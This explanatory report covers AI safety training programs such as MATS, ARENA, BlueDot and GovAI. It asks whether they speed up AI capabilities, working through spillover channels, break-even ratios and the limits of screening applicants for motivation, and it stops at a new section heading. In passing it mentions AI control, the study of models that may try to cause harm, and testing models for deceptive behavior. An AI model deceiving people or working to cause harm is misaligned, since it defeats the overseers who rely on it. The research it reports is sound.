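# How AI safety training programs try to avoid speeding up AI: screening, curriculum, placement and tracking

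## What AI safety training programs do and how they could speed up AI

AI safety training programs are courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare people to work on reducing the risk of serious harm from AI. Philanthropic donors pay for most of them, and participants usually attend free or receive a stipend. The programs are part of what people in AI safety call field-building, which is work to increase the number, skill and connections of people in the field.

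AI safety training programs are large relative to the field they train people for. 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organizations, estimate that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026 and about 300 as fellows in other kinds of work, according to 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide to field-building careers. The fellows trained in 2026 may outnumber everyone who worked in the field full time in 2025. Much of what fellows learn would be just as useful to a company trying to build more powerful AI, and some of them go on to work for one.

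### From online course to policy fellowship

Many people start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and is now based in San Francisco. Its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its courses, according to its *About us* page. In early 2026, the governance course ran either over five intensive days or part-time over five weeks.

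Bootcamps are full-time and technical. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine learning engineering for four to five weeks at a shared office in London. The first week, on the basics of neural networks, is optional. Participants then spend a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and testing models, and finish with a project. ARENA received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 cohort, which 27 people started and 26 finished. It scheduled its third cohort of 2026 for October and November, so it trains somewhat fewer than a hundred people a year.

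A research fellowship lasts longer and centers on a mentor. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) started as a part-time project run by Stanford students and is now an independent nonprofit. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project. Many of their mentors work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fellows who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, which roughly 80% of recent applicants received, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. In 2026 the program began moving to three cohorts a year. MATS reports that a cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and that its alumni grew from 446 at the start of 2026 to 631 by August.

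Policy fellowships use much the same format for different subject matter. GovAI, a research organization that studies how governments and companies should govern AI, runs three-month fellowships in London and, since October 2025, in Washington. Fellows carry out a supervised research project and attend seminars with people who work in policy. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 81 fellows for 2025, though its director's note gives 74. Applications reached 18,000 that year, and GovAI planned to have about 100 fellows in 2026.

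ARENA, MATS and GovAI each reject more than 90% of applicants. They can therefore choose people for their motives as well as their ability, if they can tell what those motives are.

### Why the border between safety and capabilities is disputed

Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more useful. A clear example is pretraining a larger model, which means training it to predict an enormous body of text. Safety work is meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, and includes technical research, evaluation and governance. A single project can be both, because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its intention.

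The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate several answers that a model gives to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. Paul Christiano, who worked on the technique at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, saw it as a basic step toward getting AI systems to do what people want. RLHF also helped turn raw text predictors into assistant products that follow instructions.

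How much this sped up AI is guesswork, but two informed people have given numerical estimates. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered more that anyone could open ChatGPT and talk to it, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained on examples of good dialogue, without RLHF, would have attracted similar attention.

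Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so that $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) by one to two weeks, and that the whole ChatGPT release would bring it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka answered that this money went more directly toward general intelligence than most AI spending did, and should be given three to five times the weight. That would raise Christiano's one to two weeks to between three and ten weeks. Habryka also saw a smaller chance that a race between companies would make the effect much larger.

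They disagree on two questions. The first is whether a substitute for RLHF would have been good enough to sell. Habryka later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as a sign that it would not, though the claim that Microsoft trained the chatbot by other means rests on an outside observer's guess. The second is who else would have developed RLHF, and how soon. Christiano was sure that somebody would have. Habryka replied that no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own version before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Neither man is neutral on this, since Christiano was defending years of his own work and Habryka had been arguing the opposite side for two years.

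Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, went further in January 2026, saying on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work" (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*). Kidd argued that the two feed each other in a loop, which RLHF set off. People often compare capabilities work to an airplane's engine and safety work to its steering. Once the steering can get passengers where they want to go, they are willing to board, and then they want a faster engine.

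Kidd could imagine only one way to do safety research without affecting capabilities before the final system is ready: a sealed laboratory with enormous resources, staffed by completely trustworthy people under strict secrecy agreements. Pure theory might avoid the problem, but Kidd thinks the last 10 to 20 years suggest that theory is not enough and that researchers need to experiment on real models. He also argues that customers will not choose a safe system that performs much worse than its rivals, so the safety methods that matter are those that work in a competitive product. Capable models help safety research too. For example, Kidd thinks AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm, could not have happened with weaker models.

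Kidd allowed that some safety research is perhaps "unnecessarily" capabilities-enhancing, and was "50-50" on whether RLHF belonged in that group. So projects still differ in how much they advance capabilities for a given gain in safety, even if all of them advance capabilities somewhat. Taken literally, Kidd's statement would leave training programs nothing to avoid, and as the head of one he has an obvious interest in that view. The same difficulty arises in current work. By Kidd's account, the field's main strategy, measured by money and staff, is now to have AI systems do much of the safety research. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, remarked that this comes uncomfortably close to AI improving itself.

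### Four channels of spillover

Capabilities spillover occurs when an effort to improve safety speeds up capabilities work. A training program can cause it in four ways.

The most direct way these programs could speed up AI is through jobs, such as when a graduate joins a team that pretrains models at a frontier lab. How much this matters depends on the counterfactual, meaning what the graduate would have done if the program had not existed or had not admitted them. A particle physicist who takes such a job but would otherwise have stayed in physics is an extra capabilities researcher, while an engineer who was about to join OpenAI anyway is not. The counterfactual can vary a lot even within one cohort. ARENA's summer 2026 cohort had people with backgrounds in particle physics, neuroscience and epidemiology, alongside eight who were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships. An employer's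 name is a poor guide to whether a graduate works on capabilities. BlueDot and GovAI both list Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the places their alumni work, and both companies employ people on safety and policy as well as on capabilities.

The skills a program teaches can cause spillover even when the program doesn't influence anyone's choice of job. An engineer who was already going to join OpenAI may arrive better at the work. In ARENA's reinforcement learning week, participants build the algorithm most associated with RLHF and practice applying it to language models. Their average confidence that they could implement RLHF, given a ready-made version of that algorithm, rose from 4.6 to 8.5 out of 10 during the course. Self-rated confidence is a weak measure of skill, but the increase does show what the course teaches, and those skills are as useful to a product team as to a safety team.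 ARENA says it selects people likely to pursue AI safety over general AI development "despite teaching skills applicable to both."

Research results can spread without anybody changing jobs, because fellows publish and any company can adopt a published method that makes its models more useful, as companies did with RLHF. MATS counts more than 215 publications by its fellows and alumni, with over 17,000 citations. Few techniques will matter as much as RLHF did. Christiano generally expected safety research to account for a small part of total progress in capabilities, because safety researchers are a small share of all AI researchers and are not trying to advance capabilities.

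Lastly, graduates found companies or join them early. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. In autumn 2026, the program added a track for founders and field-builders. A company founded for safety may still end up doing something else. Labenz recalled that one early argument for starting Anthropic was that safety researchers need frontier models to study, and Anthropic now builds some of the most capable models.

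Program staff can influence the jobs participants take, the skills they learn and the companies they start, because staff decide whom to admit, what to teach and what career advice to give. They have far less control over how research results are used after publication, and their measures against speeding up AI mostly don't address that use.

### How the objection took shape

People worried that safety work could speed up AI before that worry had much to do with training programs. Habryka recalled arguing since about 2021 that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. The argument became much harder to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. One bank estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

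Christiano's defense of RLHF appeared on January 25 of that year. The next day Habryka and a colleague, Ben Pace, posted internal messages explaining why their organization, Lightcone, was closing a Berkeley office it had opened in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes. They later made the messages public in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka wrote that ideas about AI alignment, together with the effective altruism and rationalist communities where many safety researchers had met, played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world without any of the three. In the discussion of that post, one participant estimated the resulting speedup at around five years in expectation, while another thought there was only about a 3% chance that it exceeded a decade. These estimates are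 no firmer than those for RLHF, but they are in years instead of weeks because they concern whole companies and not one method.

If bringing people together in an office could do harm this way, so could recruiting and training them. By May 2023 critics were making this argument about programs that expand the field, and MATS published a reply. One of the three criticisms it listed was that such programs drive AI hype and progress "by encouraging talent that ends up furthering capabilities." MATS called the concern real and important, argued that the program's benefits to safety far outweighed any such harm, and described the precautions it was taking.

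Programs have used or considered measures including screening applicants for safety motivation, keeping pay low and entry demanding, limiting how much general machine learning engineering they teach, steering graduates' choice of employer, giving a larger share of places to governance and evaluation, and tracking what alumni do afterward.

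## How much spillover would cancel a program's benefit

Whether these measures are worthwhile depends on how much harm spillover does. A program that sends a few graduates into capabilities work can still reduce risk overall if its other graduates do enough good.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose a program adds S safety researchers and C capabilities researchers who would not have done that work otherwise. The break-even ratio, R, is the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm would cancel the good done by one added safety researcher. The program's net effect is then equivalent to adding S − C/R safety researchers, which is positive as long as C/S is below R. If R is 10, a program that adds 20 safety researchers and 30 capabilities researchers does as much good as one that adds 17 safety researchers and no capabilities researchers.

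Estimates of R, the number of capabilities researchers whose work would cancel that of one safety researcher, are educated guesses. In its May 2023 reply to critics, MATS put R at 5 to 10 because it thought most capabilities researchers did work of little consequence, such as image generation, and that safety research had more easy discoveries left to make. On those figures, if five graduates per cohort left for capabilities work, they would cancel the work of at most one safety researcher. MATS thought it very unlikely that so many would leave.

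By March 2026 the estimate had risen at least tenfold. In a comment on Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), someone from MATS wrote that R was probably closer to 100, though 10 "isn't crazy." The commenter was almost certainly Kidd, who became MATS's CEO that year. Bergal works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds MATS and BlueDot. The commenter gave no reason for the change, and anyone who runs a training program has an interest in a high R.

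A number in this range can be derived by assuming that what matters is the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. R then equals the existing ratio, because adding people in that proportion leaves it unchanged. Another participant in the thread imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a program added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, which this participant considered a clear improvement. R would be 10 in that world, and about 32 if safety made up 3% of all AI research. A value of 100 needs a further argument, such as MATS's claim that most capabilities researchers matter little.

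But adding 500 people to each group can make the situation worse even if it improves the balance. It also brings powerful AI closer, which leaves less time for safety research. Some of that research takes a minimum amount of time however many people work on it, because each step depends on the one before. If lost time is the main harm, R could be well below the existing ratio.

### Placements are not additions

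According to the same 2026 comment, eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. That is less favorable than an earlier survey, discussed by Kidd in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, which found 1.4% to 4.1% in capabilities. If the 8:1 ratio is right, C/S is 0.125, and spillover cancels 1.25% of the program's benefit if R is 10 and 0.125% if R is 100. The program does net harm only if R is below one-eighth, that is, if one capabilities researcher does more harm than eight safety researchers do good.

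However, these figures count jobs, and the model should include only work that would not have happened without the program. Suppose a program places 80 people in safety and 10 in capabilities, but 60 of the 80 would have found safety work anyway. The program then adds only 20 safety researchers. If none of the 10 capabilities researchers would have done capabilities work otherwise, C/S is 0.5 rather than 0.125. At an R of 10, spillover then cancels 5% of the benefit, four times as much as before but still small. A similar correction probably applies to MATS. Kidd has written that the program emphasizes acceleration over conversion, meaning that it mainly speeds up people who already want to do safety research. For many fellows, it therefore adds some months or years of safety work rather than a whole career.

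The correction can also increase a program's estimated benefit. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its participants would have worked in AI or machine learning regardless. Someone who does safety work but would otherwise have done capabilities work adds one to S and subtracts one from C. With enough such people, C would be negative, and the program would slow capabilities work. The model also assumes that a company that hires a graduate would not otherwise have hired someone equally good.

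Some people clearly belong in C. In a comment on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), one person recalled helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, this participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so in 2025. The commenter guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm overall. Still, programs that persuade people to take up AI safety are the most exposed to this problem.

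### Rare cases that could outweigh the rest

MATS's estimates of R are for median researchers. A program's total harm depends on the average, which a few extreme cases can pull far above the median. MATS's argument for a high R makes this more likely, because if most capabilities researchers do work of little consequence, a minority must be responsible for most of the progress.

In late 2025 Kidd estimated that 80% of MATS alumni worked on AI safety, which would be about 357 of the 446 alumni MATS had at the start of 2026. One other graduate would cancel the program's benefit by starting a company that did as much harm as those 357 people do good.

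The 8:1 ratio would put about 45 alumni in capabilities work. If 44 of them do as little harm as an R of 100 implies, together they cancel less than half of one safety researcher's work. If the 45th is the founder just described, the average harm per person rises to about eight safety researchers' worth, enough to cancel the program's benefit, while the median stays the same.

If R is 10, the founder's company would have to do as much harm as 3,570 median capabilities researchers, and if R is 100, as much as 35,700. Only an unusual company would do that much harm. Kidd thinks it is hard for a startup to do significant harm because so much of the economy is already pushing AI forward. He allowed for exceptions, such as a new frontier company the size of Mistral, the French AI developer, or a toxic advocacy group. He also wondered about Mechanize and Calaveras, two startups that supply material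 for training AI systems by reinforcement learning. Mechanize's founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and the company aims to help AI replace human workers.

Kidd knew of only those two startups of this type from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka replied that selling reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which companies train models, had only recently become very profitable, and he offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within one or two years. He expected that encouraging young people to found AI safety organizations would, by default, produce companies like these. If he is right, the count of two mostly reflects how new the market is. Comparing 2 with 150 also treats every organization as equal in size, but the worry is that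 one of them could outweigh all the others.

There are extreme cases on the good side too, and including them in the average would raise S, which is part of Kidd's argument for encouraging founders. But another commenter pointed out that the usual reason for backing many risky startups does not carry over to AI safety, where "the downside is just as unlimited as the upside." Venture investors cannot lose more than they put in, so one great success can pay for many failures.

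### Whether field-building is to blame for the labs

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important possible examples of rare, large harm. One participant in the 2026 discussion of Bergal's post argued that, loosely speaking, all three resulted from field-building. The participant wrote that, if so, field-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date," but was unsure whether to count the labs.

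Habryka, who had made much the same connection in 2023, found this conclusion "pretty plausible" but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The same movement built a long public record of taking AI risk seriously for altruistic reasons, and it is now one of the few places people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. Habryka thought this possibly outweighed the harm from the acceleration.

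Another respondent went further and doubted that a world without the movement would have gained enough time to make much difference. They expected such a world to face the same dangers with less understanding of them. They also thought that field-building would speed up AI much less in future than it had in the past, because so much of the money and interest in AI now comes from people with no particular concern about catastrophe.

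Kidd made a related argument on The Cognitive Revolution. If ChatGPT had come out a year or two later, he said, the safety field would have done only a little more research in the meantime, because the field was tiny and grew largely through public exposure to AI. The same reasoning makes speeding up AI more harmful now, because the field has thousands of people and could do far more research in an extra month than it could in 2022. A program today probably speeds up AI by less than the early movement did, but each week lost matters more, and it is not clear which effect is larger.

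A narrower version of this dispute concerns Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which came with a seat on OpenAI's board. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought the grant's main possible harm was that it acted as an endorsement and led people from the effective altruism community to work at OpenAI. Writing before the release of GPT-5, he guessed that their presence was good on net because they gained influence and did safety work, though he did not think their capabilities work was good in itself. If he is right, even C includes some people who do more good than harm.

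Bergal thinks that field-building has done much more good than harm, even after counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and effective altruism donor convicted of fraud. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so this is a funder's judgment of its own strategy. The judgment also depends on how much better or worse the world would have been without the movement, which nobody can observe. For today's training programs, the history is most useful as evidence that a small community can help start enormous companies, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a cohort of 120 fellows would do so.

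### Safety work that mainly helps companies deploy AI

The arithmetic so far assumes that everyone with a safety job belongs in S, but some critics think many of them belong in C. A commenter on *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* asked whether most safety researchers really work on product safety, which may only make AI easier to deploy. The author replied that some people's work probably does net harm, but that everyone disagrees about whose work that is.

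A participant in the 2026 thread proposed a test for work on methods that keep today's models well behaved but would fail on systems much more intelligent than people. Under this test, the people who develop these methods should count as capabilities researchers if their work speeds up capabilities and never leads to methods that would work on such systems. The participant had once believed the most extreme version of this view but no longer did.

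Even if all alumni doing safety work at for-profit companies were counted in C, spillover would cancel only about 5.5% of the program's benefit at an R of 10. Kidd estimated that 22% of MATS alumni do such work. Adding them to the 10% or so already in C under the 8:1 ratio leaves 58% in safety and 32% in capabilities. For the program to do net harm at that R, about nine in ten of the alumni in safety jobs would have to be counted in C.

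The objection is stronger if it also lowers R. Habryka has questioned whether easily scaled applied work has made any difference to progress on safety. If the typical safety researcher achieves almost nothing, very little capabilities work would cancel the benefit, and R could be close to zero. The high estimates of R therefore depend on the assumption that the safety work that programs train people for is valuable, which is much of what the critics dispute.

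Christiano has argued that people in AI safety give too much weight to their work's side effects on capabilities. He would prefer research that yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities to research that yields one of safety and none of capabilities. He thinks avoiding all safety work that makes AI more useful would mean giving up realistic approaches for small delays. He estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and ignored the effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He also estimated that an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only perhaps 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters so much.

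Christiano's figures imply that a safety researcher causes less than a third as much acceleration as a capabilities researcher. Eight safety researchers could cause up to 2.7 times as much acceleration as the one graduate who leaves for capabilities work. Including this in C raises the cancelled share of the benefit to at most 4.6% when R is 10. The argument for a stricter rule is that researchers under commercial pressure judge the side effects of their own work poorly and too easily convince themselves that a capabilities advance is worth it.

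Christiano was more worried about people who advance capabilities on purpose. He thought that any speedup from people concerned about safety came almost entirely from their decisions to train larger models sooner, above all GPT-3 at OpenAI. This supports the idea that a few decisions by a few people cause most of the harm.

### Fewer leavers or fewer disasters

If MATS's figures are roughly right, reducing the number of graduates who leave for ordinary capabilities jobs would help little. At a ratio of 8:1 and an R of 10, halving that number would recover about 0.6% of the program's benefit. An admissions rule that did this but also turned away 1% of the people who would have become safety researchers would do more harm than good. A stricter rule makes sense only if R is much lower than MATS believes.

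Preventing a rare, large harm is a different task, because it depends on the few people who might found a company, join one very early or decide what it builds. A program could cut its capabilities share from 10% to 2% and still fail to prevent the harm if one of those people is in the remaining 2%. Habryka's rough test for field-building is whether a program mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, rather than to positions that reward helping others understand what is happening. Concern about AI risk is not a sufficient safeguard, since it was part of what led people to start the frontier labs.

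## Screening applicants for safety motivation

A motivation screen is an admissions step meant to select applicants who want to reduce AI risk. It can keep graduates out of capabilities work only if selectors can recognize this motive in an application and people who have it are less likely to take capabilities jobs later. There is some evidence on whether selectors can recognize motives, much of it from medical schools. Evidence that motives at admission predict later jobs is much harder to find.

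### How the weight on motivation changed at MATS

In 2023 MATS said its ideal applicant knew alignment research about as well as someone who had taken an introductory course, and had done technical research, ideally as a postgraduate. The ideal applicant was also strongly motivated to make a career of alignment, particularly to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Mentors did most of the choosing, because each research group, which MATS calls a stream, reviewed its own applicants.

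The main source for what happened next is a set of 31 analyses of admissions data by MATS (2026). The analyses are unsigned, dated May 10, 2026, and hosted on a website separate from the program's own. MATS's public admissions pages describe the stages of the process but don't give these figures.

For MATS cohorts 8 and 9, the two before summer 2026, reviewers scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and "AI safety motivation." It is less clear how much these scores mattered, especially for cohort 8. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* describes that cohort's review as fully decentralized, with central review beginning only in cohort 9.

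In summer 2026 MATS centralized the process. Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and picked the research tracks that interested them. A language model then removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed this light filter.

A language model also graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. For the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models and drew the most applicants, MATS combined the grades into one score:

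composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted to join. The composite score has no term for motivation. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the policy and technical governance tracks used a different rubric, which paired research skills with analytical communication.

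MATS says that roughly the top 600 applicants by composite score went on to the last stage, but its count by stage lists 804 across all tracks, of whom 638 had picked the empirical track. Applicants then chose streams, and mentors reviewed the applicants and ranked 189 of them. Of those, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

### Where motivation still counted in 2026

MATS still collected evidence of motivation, and some of it correlated with success. The application asked people to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time,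 compared with the 50% expected if the score were unrelated to ranking.

This doesn't mean that mentors were choosing people for their motives, because applicants who know the field well are likely both to give the expected order and to have better research experience. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the risk score to the composite raised the same measure of accuracy by only about three percentage points, a gain small enough to be chance. MATS does not state whether the risk score affected the first screen.

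Past involvement in AI safety was a weaker guide. The number of kinds of involvement an applicant listed scored 52.5% on the same measure, and the length of involvement scored about 60%. MATS attributes the first figure to the count treating one serious commitment the same as three superficial ones. For autumn 2026, its analysis recommended keeping the risk ranking as a low-effort screen and asking applicants what they had built, published or contributed. A memo that MATS was considering argued for filtering more aggressively on motivation.

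Connections mattered more. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of the rest, though only 250 applicants had such a referee. These referees may be able to vouch for an applicant's motives, but having one may also just show that the applicant has already found a way into the field.

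Mentors could apply their own tests of motivation at the last stage, and these tests varied widely. MATS's *summer 2026* page described one stream as suited to people already interested in AI safety, although the program as a whole did not require experience in it. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, has applicants spend ten hours on a small research project. The project shows who can do the research and enjoys it, but a person can enjoy studying neural networks without worrying about catastrophe. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that finished research and strong references counted most. Broad knowledge of AI safety counted for little because mentors did not necessarily want it, which Kidd thought might be a weakness.

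### Screening at ARENA and Anthropic

ARENA's stated selection criteria put motivation first and technical aptitude second. For its September 2025 course, it chose 31 people from about 280 applicants, using a coding test followed by interviews. It favored people who could show substantial engagement with technical AI safety, whatever their field or academic seniority.

On the last day of ARENA, 26 of the 27 participants had an offer of safety work, were applying for safety jobs, or planned to apply. This suggests that ARENA mostly admitted people who wanted to work in safety. But only four had confirmed offers, and intentions matter less after months of job searching. Participants were also not fully committed when they arrived. Their average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them was 7.7 out of 10 at the start and 8.4 by the end.

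Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and Kidd recalled its acceptance rate as about 2%. A program that selective can reject people for their motives as well as their ability. Screening for motivation is harder there, though, because a frontier lab is the fellows' most obvious next employer, and a person who joins one to work on safety may later move to another team.

### How well applications predict mentors' ratings

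MATS mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment." MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses a regression to predict the average of these four ratings from application data. According to the text, the application data account for less than 25% of the variation in average ratings (the R²) in every cohort, but the table contradicts this for two of the three cohorts.

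Even the figures in the table are probably too high. A regression on a few dozen people will partly fit noise, and more so with more features. If the features are useless, the expected R² is the number of features divided by one less than the number of people. MATS's list implies five features for cohort 7 and nine for cohorts 8 and 9, which gives the last two columns below.

| Cohort | Fellows | Reported R² | R² expected from useless features | R² after the standard correction |
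|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.077 | 0.09 | about 0 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.339 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.264 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

After the correction, "under 25%" happens to be right. Selection also biases the result in the other direction. Only people who got in have ratings, so the regression cannot show how well applications distinguish them from the people MATS rejected. If reviewers had already rejected everyone with little interest in safety, motivation would vary too little among the fellows to predict much.

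Isolating motivation is harder still, because the human review scores combine it with three measures of research ability. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that the four scores together had an R² of 0.16 in cohort 8 and 0.18 in cohort 9. Simple counts of skills and topics that a language model extracted from the same applicants' materials had an R² of only about 0.05. MATS calls this comparison unfair to the 2026 process, which used a fuller rubric.

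Mentors' ratings of "mission alignment" are also a weak test of motives. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor, which amounts to a general good or bad impression, accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A fellow who does excellent research therefore tends to get a high rating for mission alignment too. Mentors give these ratings during the program, before anyone knows where the fellow will work.

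MATS found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in across three cohorts but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings of performance. A motivation score could also influence admissions without predicting what participants go on to do, and this would take longer to notice because the relevant outcome is a participant's career rather than a mentor's rating.

### Evidence from medical schools

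Medical schools have tried for much longer to select people for their motives, and researchers have compared accepted and rejected applicants. In *A qualitative analysis of statements on motivation of applicants for medical school*, Wouters, Bakker and colleagues (2014) classified applicants' written reasons for applying. Autonomous motivation means doing something because you enjoy it or think it worthwhile, while controlled motivation comes from rewards or pressure. Autonomous reasons were the main type for 75.4% of selected applicants and 74.9% of rejected ones. Controlled reasons were slightly more common among selected applicants, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

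The Netherlands offered a better test, because its medical schools admitted some students through a selection procedure, some by lottery and some automatically for top grades. *Motivation of medical students* (Wouters, Croiset and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 357 students at one Amsterdam school. Selected students reported somewhat stronger motivation than the others (d = 0.32, about a third of a standard deviation), but their type of motivation was not significantly different. To select students for the main course, the school had scored activities from the previous three years, such as health care work, and required proof of them, rather than relying on applicants' statements.

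Being selected may itself have caused some of that difference. Many selected students said that selection had increased their motivation, for example by making them feel capable or part of a special group. Students selected a few months earlier were also more motivated than those selected three years earlier. This suggests that the boost fades but doesn't establish it, because the study compared different students at one time instead of following the same students over time. The possible boost gives AI safety programs a reason to distrust surveys of new fellows as evidence that their screening worked.

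In a larger study, *A multi-site study on medical school selection, performance, motivation and engagement* (Wouters, Croiset and colleagues, 2017), selected students at three Dutch schools had no better quality of motivation than students admitted by lottery, though only 35% of students responded.

Statements reveal so little partly because applicants know what selectors want to read. In *What Do They Want Me To Say?*, a study of medical school admissions, applicants admitted giving the answers they thought the school would find most acceptable. AI safety programs have the same problem. MATS says on its website that it wants applicants who are committed to alignment, security and responsible governance, "not just a general career in AI," and who already know the main models of AI risk. An engineer who mainly wants to advance their career could quickly learn the expected answers.

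MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes two practices that make it harder to coach applicants. Applicants may not use language models to write any part of the application unless a particular test allows it, and staff check for this. MATS also sends referees its own questions instead of accepting a prepared letter. The ban on language models can't stop applicants from learning what to say. A referee who has seen an applicant turn down better-paid work, or spend years on a safety problem, is a better source on their motivation than anything the applicant writes.

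### When an imperfect screen helps

Suppose that 100 people apply to a program. If admitted, 90 would go on to safety work and 10 to capabilities work. A motivation screen correctly rejects 6 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 18 of the 90. Of the 76 people who pass, 4 would go on to capabilities work, which is 5.3% compared with 10% of all applicants. Three-quarters of the people rejected would have worked on safety.

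Whether this is an improvement depends on how many places the program has. The table assumes the program fills them at random from the eligible applicants.

| Places | Without the screen | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 in safety, 2 in capabilities | 18.9 in safety, 1.1 in capabilities |
| 100 | 90 in safety, 10 in capabilities | 72 in safety, 4 in capabilities |

With 20 places, another applicant takes the place of each person the screen rejects, so the program produces about one more safety researcher and about one fewer capabilities researcher. If the break-even ratio is 10, nearly all of the benefit comes from the extra safety researcher, so the screen is useful mainly because it stops the program from wasting places.

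If the program has 100 places for its 100 applicants, there is nobody to replace the people the screen rejects. The program loses 18 safety researchers to avoid 6 capabilities researchers, which is worthwhile only if one capabilities researcher does more harm than three safety researchers do good. At a break-even ratio of 10, the screen stops helping once the program has more than about 80 places.

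MATS seems to be firmly in the first situation, with 2,203 applicants for 126 offers. But mentors ranked only 189 people, which left 63 on the waiting list. If the same screen had turned away 24% of the people with offers, about 30 places would have gone to people on that list. The cohort would have had about six more future safety researchers and six fewer leavers. That gain would disappear if the replacements did about a fifth to a quarter less good on average than the people they replaced.

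It is hard to say how large the difference in ability would be. MATS itself concluded that fine distinctions among the strongest applicants are largely guesswork. If so, a program loses little by choosing someone who cares more about safety over someone with a slightly higher score. This is a reason to give motives more weight, provided that staff can judge motives better than they can judge research ability.

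A real screen would probably be worse than the imagined one. Suppose it were only as good at spotting future leavers as MATS's risk ranking is at spotting the people mentors want. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, it would catch about 4 of the 10 leavers with the same 18 wrong rejections, and leavers would still make up 7.7% of those accepted. Screening also wrongly rejects more people for each leaver it catches when leavers are rare. If only 2 applicants in 100 would leave, the imagined screen would catch about 1 and wrongly reject about 20 others.

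Rejected applicants may still go into capabilities work. An engineer who was going to join a frontier lab anyway can still do so after a program turns them down, and the program has only avoided making them better at the job. Some of the 18 people the screen wrongly rejects may also take capabilities jobs because they couldn't get into safety.

### Changes of mind and narrower views

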